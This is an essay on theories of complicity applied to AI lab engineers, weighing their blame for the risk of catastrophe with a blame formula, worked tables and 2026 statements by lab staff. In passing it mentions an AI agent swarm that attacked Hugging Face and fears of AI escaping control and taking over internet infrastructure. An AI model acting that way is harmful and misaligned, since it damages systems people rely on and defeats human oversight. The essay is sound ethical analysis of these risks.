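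Freedom of trade is the hardest of these reasons to classify as moral or merely legal. Hurd and Moore propose a shopkeeper's privilege that doesn't depend on the seller's state of mind, so he may be as culpable as any other knowing helper, and the law may exempt him only to protect commerce. But they also tentatively offer a moral basis for the privilege, that other people's bad behaviour shouldn't reduce our own liberties. On that view, a grocer does nothing wrong by selling bread to a man he knows to be a burglar. They admit that the idea is sketchy, and while it seems right for bread, it seems wrong for a gun the buyer will use in a murder. The strength of the argument presumably depends on how much harm the customer will do and how important the seller's freedom is.

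Most of these reasons weaken outside a courtroom. Consistent with this, Mellema (2011) argues in *Legal versus Moral Complicity* that moral complicity covers more conduct than legal complicity. He makes an exception for strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results and so presumably don't object to help that changes nothing. The wider scope creates a problem, because a listener can't tell from the word "complicit" how much blame the speaker has in mind. Someone who hears that an engineer is complicit in a death may think of the men who supplied Zyklon B, when the speaker only meant that the engineer ought to feel uneasy.

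### Kutz and the Dresden bombers

If being replaceable cleared Asha, it would clear all 2,000 engineers, and the same reply applies to institutions in general. Christopher Kutz (2000) observes in *Complicity* that most of the serious harms of modern life come from institutions and that one member rarely affects whether they happen. He therefore rejects the premise that people are responsible only for the difference they make.

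Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. He regards the raids as inhumane and of no strategic value. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed on the ground, so each could truthfully tell the survivors that he had made no difference. Under Kutz's complicity principle, each airman is accountable anyway, because he intentionally took part in what the group did. He is linked to the deaths by a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something people do together. Navigators had this intention just as much as the men who released the bombs.

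For Kutz, a participatory intention meets the "threshold condition" of accountability. This leaves open how much each airman has to answer for, so Kutz isn't calling every airman a mass murderer. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, by the political theorist Peter Levine, explains what this accountability could involve. The airmen have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. They ought to regret it, remember it and examine themselves, and perhaps actively support peace with post-war Germany. There would be something morally wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what happened because he hadn't changed the number of dead.

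The most serious objection is that Kutz moves too quickly from the claim that no airman made a difference to the claim that none caused the fire. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be strange to say that neither caused his death. The airmen might be responsible in the same way, as joint causes of the fire, in which case Dresden doesn't show that blame can do without causation. The objection matters for people whose actions really had no effect. Suppose one crew had engine trouble over the North Sea and turned back. They had set out intending to do their part, but it seems wrong to hold them accountable for the deaths in the same way as the crews who reached Dresden. Kutz could reply that they are less accountable, but he would then need something besides participation to explain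 why, and the obvious candidate is that they did not help cause the deaths.

His argument is still a good reply to anyone who thinks that being replaceable removes all blame, but what it covers depends on the joint project. The airmen's project was the bombing. Engineers at a frontier lab share the project of building and releasing a model, so the principle covers wrongs in building or releasing it, but not a crime that a stranger later commits with it.

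It is also less clear that an employee who just does her job has a participatory intention. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, the philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer argues instead that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. This could explain the guilt of a conscientious official in a criminal regime who gives no thought to its goals, but it would explain much less at a company that has mostly decent principles and does one reckless thing.

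### Moore and Gardner on causing

Michael Moore keeps causation as a basis for blame and doubts that complicity is a distinct one. In *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability* (2007), he asks how a helper's act must relate to a death that someone else brings about. A murderer has to cause the death. Someone who attempts murder needn't cause it but must intend it, and a conspirator can be held responsible for it because of his agreement with the killer. Lawyers treat accomplices as a fourth group with its own relation to the death, but Moore thinks they mostly aren't one.

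Moore divides accomplices into several kinds. Some help to cause the harm, so they are to blame for much the same reason as the principal. Others raise the chance of it, as a lookout does even if the police never come. Some are culpable for what was in their minds, like people guilty of attempts, and some answer for others because they belong to the same group. This is useful for moral judgement because causing, as Moore understands it, comes in degrees, so a helper can be less to blame than the principal on the same scale. Raising the chance of harm also comes in degrees, which helps when nobody can trace the effect of one person's help.

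Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, objects to Moore's view that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. On that view, a woman who causes a man to kill has caused the death. Gardner accepts only a weaker rule, that a causal contribution to a contribution is itself a contribution. People can contribute to a death by procuring it, making it easier or failing to prevent it, and these contributions differ in kind as well as in amount. An accomplice contributes through another person's decision, so her wrong is different from the killer's even though both lead to the same death. Gardner thinks one person sometimes commits both wrongs.

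Moore answers, as Gardner reports it, that a choice could mark such a boundary only if human choices were exempt from the laws of cause and effect. That seems too strong, because a choice can have causes and still matter to how we describe what other people did, as when we distinguish persuading someone from pushing him. But the dispute matters less to the degree of blame than to the structure of the criminal law. The two agree that helpers usually contribute causally, though Gardner thinks they always do. Moore makes an exception for some, and discusses the man who bought a ticket to hear the saxophonist.

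In another reply, Duff (2007) identifies a bigger gap in an account based on causing. Even if Moore is right about what accomplices do, Duff argues, their intentions and foresight leave room for complicity as a separate basis of liability. Two people might raise the chance of a robbery by the same amount, one by leaving a ladder in the garden as usual and the other by putting it there for the robbers. Any account of how much blame they deserve must include their states of mind and some way to combine these with what they contributed.

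### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to combine them. In a 2017 précis of their book, they distinguish complicity from two things that resemble it. People who carry out a wrong together are all principals. People whose involvement could never have contributed to the wrong, such as someone who pardons it long afterwards, aren't complicit in it, though they may be at fault in some other way. Everyone in between is complicit, to a degree that depends on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, gives the formula in symbols:

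CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is how blameworthy the act of complicity is *pro tanto*, meaning before one considers anything that might justify it. The other letters stand for the factors:

- **BF, badness:** how bad the principal wrong is. This is separate from how blameworthy the principal is.
- **RF, responsibility:** whether the helper acted voluntarily, whether she knew that she was contributing, and whether she knew that the principal's act was wrong. It is enough that she could and should have known. If any of the three conditions fails completely, RF is zero.
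- **CF, contribution:** how essential her help was and how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes. It also includes whether she could undo the help, when she gave it, whether she helped to make the plan and how readily she went along with it.
- **SP, shared purpose:** how far she has the same aims as the principal.

Because the badness of the wrong is separate from the principal's blame, a helper can be more to blame than the person he helps. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing by pulling the trigger, but he acts under duress and so has little or no responsibility, while Sam is fully responsible for his part. The second term, RF × SP, means that wanting the wrong increases complicity but isn't required for it. Lepora and Goodin say that contributing knowingly is enough for moral complicity, even if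 the helper doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims or act jointly with him.

Invented numbers for the case of the relief director illustrate the formula. She pays a militia to let food through, which helps it buy bullets for its raids on villages. Badness and shared purpose run from 0 to 100, responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1, and the raids score 80 for badness. The director could pull out, but thousands of hungry people depend on the food, so her responsibility is 0.75. The fees are a small part of the militia's income, so her contribution is 0.1. She hopes the raids fail, so her shared purpose is 0. Her blame is (0.75 × 80 × 0.1) + (0.75 × 0) = 6.

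| Helper | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who hands over the agency's cash at gunpoint | 0 | 80 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Director who pays for access | 0.75 | 80 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Arms shipper who doesn't care about the raids | 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Arms shipper who wants the villages emptied | 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 30 | 70 |

The order looks right. The table puts the director and the indifferent shipper on the same scale without treating them alike, which none of the legal tests can do. A strict knowledge rule would convict both, while a strict purpose rule would acquit them.

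The order depends on the inputs, though. If the militia could easily buy bullets elsewhere, someone might cut the shipper's contribution from 0.5 to 0.05, which would reduce his blame to 4, less than the director's. Lepora and Goodin's account makes such a large cut harder to defend. According to Reagle's summary, they count help as potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some of the ways it might happen. A back-up assassin who never fires has made such a contribution. So being replaceable can lower the contribution figure, but not to zero.

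The second term of the formula does not depend on how bad the wrong is, which has an odd result. Suppose a man enthusiastically helps his friend dodge a train fare, with a badness of 1, a contribution of 0.5, full responsibility and a shared purpose of 30. He scores 0.5 + 30 = 30.5, about five times as much as the director whose money buys bullets. The number for shared purpose would have to reflect how bad the purpose is. One way is to score it from 0 to 1 and multiply it by badness. A score of 0.375 would leave the hostile shipper at 70 and put the fare dodger's friend below 1.

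A more general objection is that these factors have no units, so the result can't be more reliable than the guesses that go into it. That is a good reason not to take the difference between 40 and 70 literally. The formula still helps locate disagreements. Two people who reach different verdicts on the director can check whether they disagree about her freedom to leave, the importance of the fees or the badness of the raids. As with the sliding scale in Taamneh, a strong factor can make up for a weak one, but here nobody has to turn the total into a verdict.

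### Sarch on condoning

The director and the indifferent shipper both score 0 for shared purpose, though the director hates the raids and the shipper does not care about them. Sarch (2015), in *Condoning the Crime*, thinks the familiar mental elements miss this kind of attitude. He argues that an accomplice's guilty state of mind is best understood as condoning the crime. He draws on an older approach based on agency law, the rules for when one person is legally responsible for what another does, for example because he authorised or later endorsed it.

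Suppose three people work on Ben's project. One hopes the detentions will succeed. Another doesn't want them but accepts them for the sake of a good contract. The third is the colleague who hates the project and stays only to add her check. The purpose rule separates the first from the other two, and the knowledge rule treats all three alike. A rule about condoning would put the line between the second and the third, where most people would probably put it.

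Sarch also argues that the law should recognise degrees of complicity. Earlier reformers wanted this because some helpers contribute more than others, but he thinks differences in state of mind are a separate reason for it. The abstract of an earlier draft, which a judges' blog reproduced in *Mens Rea for Complicity*, proposed distinguishing full from lesser complicity. He uses "condoning" differently from Lepora and Goodin, who use it to mean forgiving a wrong. In their view, forgiving a wrong makes a person complicit only if it contributes to the wrong, for instance by encouraging the wrongdoer to do it again.

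Condoning a crime is hard to distinguish from knowing about it or wanting it. Anyone who knows about a crime and keeps helping has, in a sense, decided to put up with it. Judge Parker found assent in the mere fact that a seller could have refused, and if condoning means no more than that, it is the same as the knowledge rule. If it means approving of the crime, it comes close to wanting it, and the gun seller who doesn't care who gets shot may escape liability. A defender of the idea can judge whether people condone a crime by what they do once they know. Some ask for other work, limit their help or report the problem, and others carry on as before. But an employee can also write a memo of protest and then do the same work. Since these responses vary so much, condoning is a better guide to how much blame someone deserves than to whether a jury should convict her.

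### Helping a wrong and acting rightly

The director's score of 6 doesn't settle whether she should have paid. Suppose the food keeps 2,000 people alive who would otherwise starve, and there is no other road. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that contributing to a wrong is wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. On this view she is complicit in the raids and also right to pay. Hajdin, who counts help as substantial only if it does more harm than good, would say she isn't complicit at all.

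The two descriptions recommend the same payment, but the choice between them affects what the director does afterwards. Lepora and Goodin think it better to admit that a lesser evil is an evil than to deny doing wrong because one's intentions are pure. A director who admits it has a reason to haggle over the fee, track what the militia buys and keep looking for another road, while one who thinks she has done nothing wrong can treat the fee as a routine expense.

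The case for justified complicity extends beyond aid work. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people to death unless their captive tortures one. If the captive should do it, then it seems that any wrong could be justified in some imaginable circumstances. Many people resist this conclusion and agree with the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom Gardner quotes, that a decent person may have to let a lie come into the world but must not let it come through him. One reason to agree is that the opposite view lets anyone who can credibly threaten something worse recruit good people to do wrong.

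Gardner thinks that everyone has reason to care about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them, but that people are usually better placed to prevent their own. His view therefore gives would-be collaborators less support than the kidnapping story suggests. The director knows exactly what she pays, but she knows much less about what the militia would do, or who else would feed the villages, if she left.

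Aid agencies have faced this choice and disagreed. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million refugees fled to camps in Zaire and Tanzania, where the men who had organised the killing took control, diverted food and used the camps to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in late 1994. Other sections stayed into the following year and tried to change conditions from inside. Both decisions were defensible. The refugees needed doctors, but that summer's cholera epidemic was over and other agencies were still there, so the French section's departure was less likely to lead to deaths than it would have been in July.

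The French section's decision shows that a claim of justified complicity is more credible when the answer can change with the facts. The director can say in advance that she will stop paying if the fees reach a fifth of the militia's income or if a safe road opens, and other people can see whether she does. If she keeps paying however the situation changes, the reasons she gave probably weren't her real ones.

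It also helps if the good is specific and near. Outsiders can count trucks and weigh children, but they can't check whether the director's presence makes the militia gentler than it would have been. Claims about what would have happened otherwise are easy to make and hard to refute, and the claim that careful AI labs must stay in the race is partly a claim of this kind.

Personal gain is a weaker sign of complicity than people often suppose. The director draws a salary, and the food still saves lives. But the person who gains from staying usually also estimates how bad it would be to leave, and she will tend to overestimate it even if she is honest. Someone else should make the estimate, preferably someone whom a mistake would harm. If villagers who have lived through the raids still want the food convoys to continue, that is better evidence for paying the militia than anything the director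 could say. If they don't, she needs a very good reason to keep paying.

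## What AI lab engineers know, and how their blame is argued

The director of a relief agency can find out what a militia does with the agency's money, but an engineer at a frontier lab has no such check, because the harm she may be helping to cause mostly lies in the future. She has to rely on what she sees in her own work and on what colleagues and managers say about the rest. Colleagues and managers said a great deal in the second half of 2026, much of it in public.

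### The July letter

On 28 July, the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

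A few of the signatories lead the labs or their research, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Others are ordinary researchers and engineers. An early copy of the letter had 1,171 names, and by 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

Signing the call for a slowdown was hardly an act of dissent at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies approved of it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI agreeing that it may be necessary to pace development and Anthropic welcoming the "broad agreement". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and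 *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports only a general statement from Google about developing AI safely.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi praises the letter's wording for letting people with different views sign. The signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and they don't spell out any threat to human survival. Zvi also concludes that many lab employees are "terrified", but the wording makes that harder to infer, because people can sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

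An engineer's signature shows that by July 2026 she was aware of some risk of AI escaping human control. That alone doesn't make her reckless, because the letter leaves open whether the risk is substantial or unjustifiable. Some signatories went further in personal comments. One member of OpenAI's technical staff described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must co-ordinate to slow it down in order to survive. His comment is strong evidence of what he believes, but little evidence of what his colleagues believe. Not signing is weaker evidence still, since an engineer may have thought the danger exaggerated or the request too timid, or may not have been asked.

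### Warnings from executives and leavers

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called building the technology too fast "reckless", though he presumably did not mean the legal term. Altman said he agreed about the need to pace development, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

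After that, an Anthropic engineer could hardly claim nobody had warned her. But Amodei also told her that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and that extra time could greatly reduce the danger. If she trusts him, she may believe both that the risk is serious and that her work is justified.

The company's prospectus for its stock-market listing is weaker evidence. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that the prospectus devoted 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one about a threat to humanity's existence. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so a warning there can reflect legal caution as much as actual fear.

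Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September, having just resigned, he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes two Anthropic researchers who replied in agreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising models, said that concern generally rises with seniority.

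If Marks is right, the employees with the most power are also the most aware of the danger. That weakens the defence that a lab's leaders sincerely think the risk is negligible, and it makes the company a more plausible principal. It also suggests that junior engineers may be less worried than the headlines imply, which weakens the case for treating them as accomplices.

Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss as advertising, though sceptics suspect that such warnings promote AI by presenting it as powerful enough to end the world. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, but Zvi, in *AI #195*, notes that he has since pledged to donate his equity. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger or about what his former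 colleagues think.

Coxon's account is also less sweeping than his most quoted sentence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

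Others have left for different reasons. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind resigned in July over the company's deal with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV reports that more than 250 employees had backed a petition he organised. He feared that a government would misuse the product, so a colleague could share his worry without thinking that AI would ever escape control.

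Surveys avoid the problem that worried people are the most likely to speak out. In late 2023, the best-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents did not work at frontier labs, and all answered before the events of 2026.

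### From a workforce to one engineer

If lab engineers held the same views as the researchers in that survey, a critic who assumed that a randomly chosen engineer put the danger at 10% or more would be wrong about half the time. That is a good reason to ask her what she believes, but far too little evidence to convict her or denounce her by name.

Divided work makes it harder to infer what an engineer knows. Someone who speeds up data storage may know only what is in the news, and nothing about the latest safety test results. Companies also guard the information that bears most directly on the danger. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. The three had worried that new designs could make the systems harder to understand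 or control. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising concerns, which they dispute. Whatever the reason, the dismissals might lead a colleague to ask fewer questions. That is wilful blindness only if she already strongly suspects a particular fact, and most people who avoid asking questions don't.

Secrecy explains only some of the engineers' differences of opinion. One engineer may put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another, who has read the same test results, at 0.1%, because they disagree about how quickly the technology will improve or whether people will catch failures in time. Neither is lying or refusing to look at the evidence. A court can sensibly ask whether a driver knew about the gun in the car, because the gun's presence is a matter of fact. It can't check an engineer's forecast that way, but it can ask what warnings she received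 and how she responded.

Dates matter for the same reason. An engineer who joined in 2022 had much less reason for alarm than one who stayed after July 2026. Everything an employer has said since an engineer joined can support the case against her current work, but not the case against work she did before those statements.

### Roles, shares and machine-written code

Coxon's old job was to make models more capable, and a lab can't train a better model without people doing that work. Asha's infrastructure contributes almost as directly. Other employees test models for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft, sell them or run the payroll. All of them help the company, but a critic who thinks the training itself is wrong has a much stronger complaint against the pretraining team than against the payroll clerk.

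Many of these people are paid partly in shares. At Anthropic, according to Coxon, no shares vest until an employee has worked there for six months, which gives her a reason to stay while she is learning how the company behaves. But owning shares is a poor measure of her part in any wrong. Coxon still owned part of OpenAI after he had left and condemned it, and an engineer who gives away her shares but keeps training models contributes as much as before. Shares are better evidence of bias, because someone whose savings depend on the company's success has a motive to find its arguments convincing.

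AI systems now do part of the work too. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years they have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These are the companies' own figures, which nobody outside has checked, and a company that sells coding tools benefits from a high number.

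Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that engineers now contribute less. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines of code a day, as she always has, but now also directs a model that writes another 400. She writes only 20% of the code, but five times as much code depends on her. Lines of code are a crude measure of progress, and if any colleague could direct the model equally well, losing her would matter less than the fivefold figure suggests. But she can't pass responsibility to the model, which on Coco's account has no guilty mind.

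### The case against the engineers

Joe Rogero, a critic of the labs, has called capabilities work there (making models more powerful) one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. The argument is strongest when it starts from what the labs' own staff say. If there is a serious chance that the technology will kill everyone, and the people responsible for preventing that have no plan for the most dangerous systems, then bringing those systems closer is among the most harmful things an ordinary employee could do. A good salary and a stimulating job are trivial in comparison, and even a small part in such a harm would matter.

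Rogero's word "mistake" concerns what engineers should do, and someone can make a terrible mistake without being much to blame for it. Rogero's argument depends only on an engineer's work contributing to the danger. To accuse her, one would also have to show a mental element, and the obvious reply is that many informed people think the danger is small. If they are right, there is no grave mistake, and if they are wrong but have thought carefully, their mistake is innocent.

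Some critics supply the missing element by accusing engineers of negligence or wilful ignorance. The charges differ because only the wilfully ignorant engineer suspected the danger. Criminal courts normally require more than negligence to convict an accomplice, but negligence is a fair basis for some moral blame, especially as reading a published risk report takes an afternoon. Coxon's remark about OpenAI is roughly this kind of accusation. The charge has no force against an engineer who has read the reports and disagrees with the critics, because calling her ignorant assumes that nobody could know the facts and reach her conclusion.

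The comparison with tobacco avoids this dispute because it concerns what people in a harmful industry knew. Few people now excuse a chemist who knew what cigarettes did to smokers and worked to make them more addictive, even though cigarettes are lawful, their makers pay ordinary wages, and any chemist who resigned was easy to replace. The comparison favors AI engineers in one way, since tobacco companies publicly denied the danger for decades and an employee could at least say she had believed them, while an engineer whose chief executive writes essays about catastrophe can't say that.

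But the comparison relies on a kind of knowledge that AI engineers don't have. The chemist could be practically certain that some smokers would die, even though she couldn't name them, while Asha thinks that a catastrophe probably won't happen. Tobacco also has few benefits to weigh against the deaths it causes, whereas AI may save lives. The comparison works better for harms that are already certain to happen to somebody, such as fraud committed with a chatbot. For those harms, though, the tobacco chemist's position resembles that of an engineer at a telephone company, whom hardly anyone blames. The two differ in how much good their product does and how closely the harm is tied to its normal use.

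Critics also extend the charge to people like Chen, who do safety research. They argue that a lab can't sell a model that insults its customers or helps them build weapons, so work that makes models better behaved also makes them profitable, and the profits pay for larger models. Amodei (2026) unintentionally gives this argument some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If so, Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it hire the talented people who make its models more powerful.

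This accusation depends on a very low conduct threshold, like the English rule that any help is enough, combined with knowledge of the side effect. If the law required help to be aimed at the wrong, as specific direction does, Chen would have a good answer. The more basic reply is that brakes also let people drive faster, and nobody thinks cars should go without them. Safety research is open to criticism when it mainly persuades regulators or customers that a dangerous model is safe. The criticism is much weaker when the research removes dangers from a model the lab was going to release anyway.

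### The case for them

The simplest defence is that the danger is small. An engineer who honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million is not consciously running a substantial risk, so she isn't reckless. A critic who thinks the true figure is 20% disagrees with her estimate but hasn't shown that she is at fault. This defence works only if her estimate is tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so an engineer who believes that figure can't simply call the danger remote. She also has to argue that the risk is worth running.

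Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, refusing to build AI also leads to deaths, though nobody will sue over a delayed cure. This argument matters only if the test is recklessness, which requires an unjustifiable risk. An engineer accused under a purpose rule would not need to justify the risk.

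The size of the benefits is a better reason for building AI eventually than for building it at the present speed. Suppose a year's delay means that ten million people die whom better medicine would have saved. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill eight billion, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or about an eighth of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly, so by his own account the benefits don't justify hurrying. They may still justify working at a lab that is trying to slow the whole industry, because no single lab, let alone one engineer, can impose a year's delay on everyone.

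That is close to his main defence, that a careful lab is better than leaving the field to careless ones. He argues that a successful company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to copy them, not that Anthropic must build dangerous systems before others do. He asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He admits a "real tension", since the leading company has the most influence on safety but also accelerates everyone else.

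Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company is running two races at once and draws its rivals into both. If the safety practices it spreads are still far from adequate, as he believes, they don't justify the faster progress. Coxon made a related complaint, that Anthropic's staff think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel obliged to do it themselves. But employees of every lab can hold that belief, and if the staff of five companies each stay in the race to protect the world from the other four, all five go faster.

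Zvi's objection is serious, but it doesn't show that the defence is always false, since one of the five may be more careful than the others. Outsiders can test some of the claims by checking whether a company gives independent evaluators the access it promised and whether it ever delays a profitable release. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise would be worth more if he had said what evidence would convince him.

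An engineer who uses this defence concedes that she knowingly contributes to a risk, unlike one who argues that the danger is small. She claims that her complicity is justified, which is closer to the English defence of acting reasonably than to a denial that any threshold has been met. The defence covers her only if she has reason to think her own lab is the careful one.

Safety researchers have a narrower argument, that they need access to the most advanced models. Amodei writes that experiments on the weak models of 2023 would have taught researchers little about today's risks, whereas current models are a "gold mine" of insight. Outsiders often can't study them closely enough. The argument was stronger before labs began to let independent evaluators in. Anthropic now gives staff of the evaluation organisation METR access like an employee's, but still tells its own people not to share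 model designs with them. A safety researcher inside can therefore learn things that an embedded outsider can't, but she may lose her job if she tells anyone, as happened to the three at OpenAI.

### Advice that depends on the job

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which many people worried about AI consult, says that whether lab work is justified depends on the role and the company. Someone who designs tests that could delay a release may reduce the danger, while someone with the same opinions who makes training cheaper may increase it. The charity mainly considers what a person's work contributes, much as international tribunals ask whether help had a substantial effect, but it also considers whether the effect is good or bad.

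Judging jobs separately is more accurate than judging the whole workforce, but it is hard for an engineer choosing a job. She must judge the company from outside, usually while it is trying to recruit her, and because labs move people between teams, she may be doing a different job a year later. Rogero could add that the advice is too easy to satisfy, because nearly everyone can describe their own role as a good one. An engineer can guard against this by deciding before she joins which work she would refuse, and telling someone who doesn't own shares in the company.

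## The thresholds applied to four engineers

An engineer deciding in advance which work to refuse needs to know when continuing would make her an accomplice. The answer depends on the threshold, and even under a single threshold it can depend on which wrong she is accused of helping with.

Judging Asha, Ben, Chen and Dana requires a few more assumptions. The lab's leaders know that their next model is gravely dangerous, have no good reason to run the risk, and train the model anyway. This sets aside the objection that the lab is doing nothing wrong, which would clear everyone except Ben. Asha and Chen both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Dana does the same work as Asha but only suspects serious danger, and nobody has told her anything specific. Ben's customer goes ahead with the detentions.

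### Two tables of verdicts

In this table, the catastrophe has happened and is the wrong in question for everyone except Ben, whose wrong is always the detentions. A "yes" means that the person meets the threshold, not that any court could try her. The last row gives an amount of blame.

| Threshold | Asha | Ben (detentions) | Chen | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No | Only if he wants the detentions | No | No |
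| Knowledge and substantial effect | No | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge and specific direction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Awareness of a substantial likelihood | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Graded moral blame | Some, perhaps a great deal | A great deal | Little | Some |

Now suppose the wrong is exposing the public to the danger, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

| Threshold | Asha | Ben (detentions) | Chen | Dana |
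|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes, if wanting the training is enough | Only if he wants the detentions | No | Not unless wilfully blind |
| Knowledge and substantial effect | Yes | Yes | Depends on his effect | Not unless wilfully blind |
| Knowledge and specific direction | Depends on which training is wrongful | Yes | No | Not unless wilfully blind |
| Awareness of a substantial likelihood | Yes | Yes | Depends on his effect | Probably |
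| Graded moral blame | Much the same | The same | Much the same | Much the same |

Asha neither wants the catastrophe nor is practically certain of it, so she lacks both purpose and knowledge. Specific direction can't make her an accomplice either, because it is required in addition to knowledge. A 10% chance is probably too low to be a substantial likelihood.

If the wrong is endangering people, Asha knowingly helps with it every day she works. Her personal effect may be only 65 minutes, but tribunals look at the role a helper fills, and hers is central to the lab's main project. Whether she acts with purpose is less certain. She wants the training to succeed, and the *Model Penal Code*'s treatment of reckless crimes suggests this could be enough. On a stricter view, she would have to want people to be in danger, and she doesn't.

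Whether she meets the specific direction threshold depends on how much of the lab's training is wrongful. If all of it is, her infrastructure is directed at the wrong. If only one run is reckless and she built the infrastructure for every run alike, her help looks like the general assistance that the Perišić majority thought insufficient in most cases.

The Code also connects the two tables. Under its rule for crimes defined by their results, someone who helped with the training could be an accomplice in the deaths too, if the catastrophe happened and she was reckless about that risk. Asha's "no" under purpose therefore protects her only where the law has no such rule.

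Ben's verdicts don't change, because a human customer intends the detentions either way. But the purpose row now gives an odd result, since most people would think Ben worse than Asha. The purpose test clears him if he is merely indifferent to whether anyone uses his tool, while she may meet it because she wants the lab's training to go well, even though a catastrophe would horrify her.

The verdict on Chen depends on how his research affects the board's decision to release the model. Suppose that without his research, the board would have had a 50% chance of approving a model with a 10% risk of catastrophe, making the overall risk 5%. His work reduces the model's risk to 8% but persuades the board to approve it, so the overall risk rises to 8%. The public is worse off, although the model is safer. He would have had to reduce the model's risk below 5% to leave the public better off. If the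 board would have approved the model anyway, his work only reduces the risk, and it would be strange to call him an accomplice to a catastrophe.

Dana does not meet a knowledge standard unless she deliberately avoids confirming a specific fact that she strongly suspects. She would more easily meet a standard that requires only awareness of a substantial likelihood. If she already thinks the lab is very likely running a grave risk, she needs no further facts to meet it.

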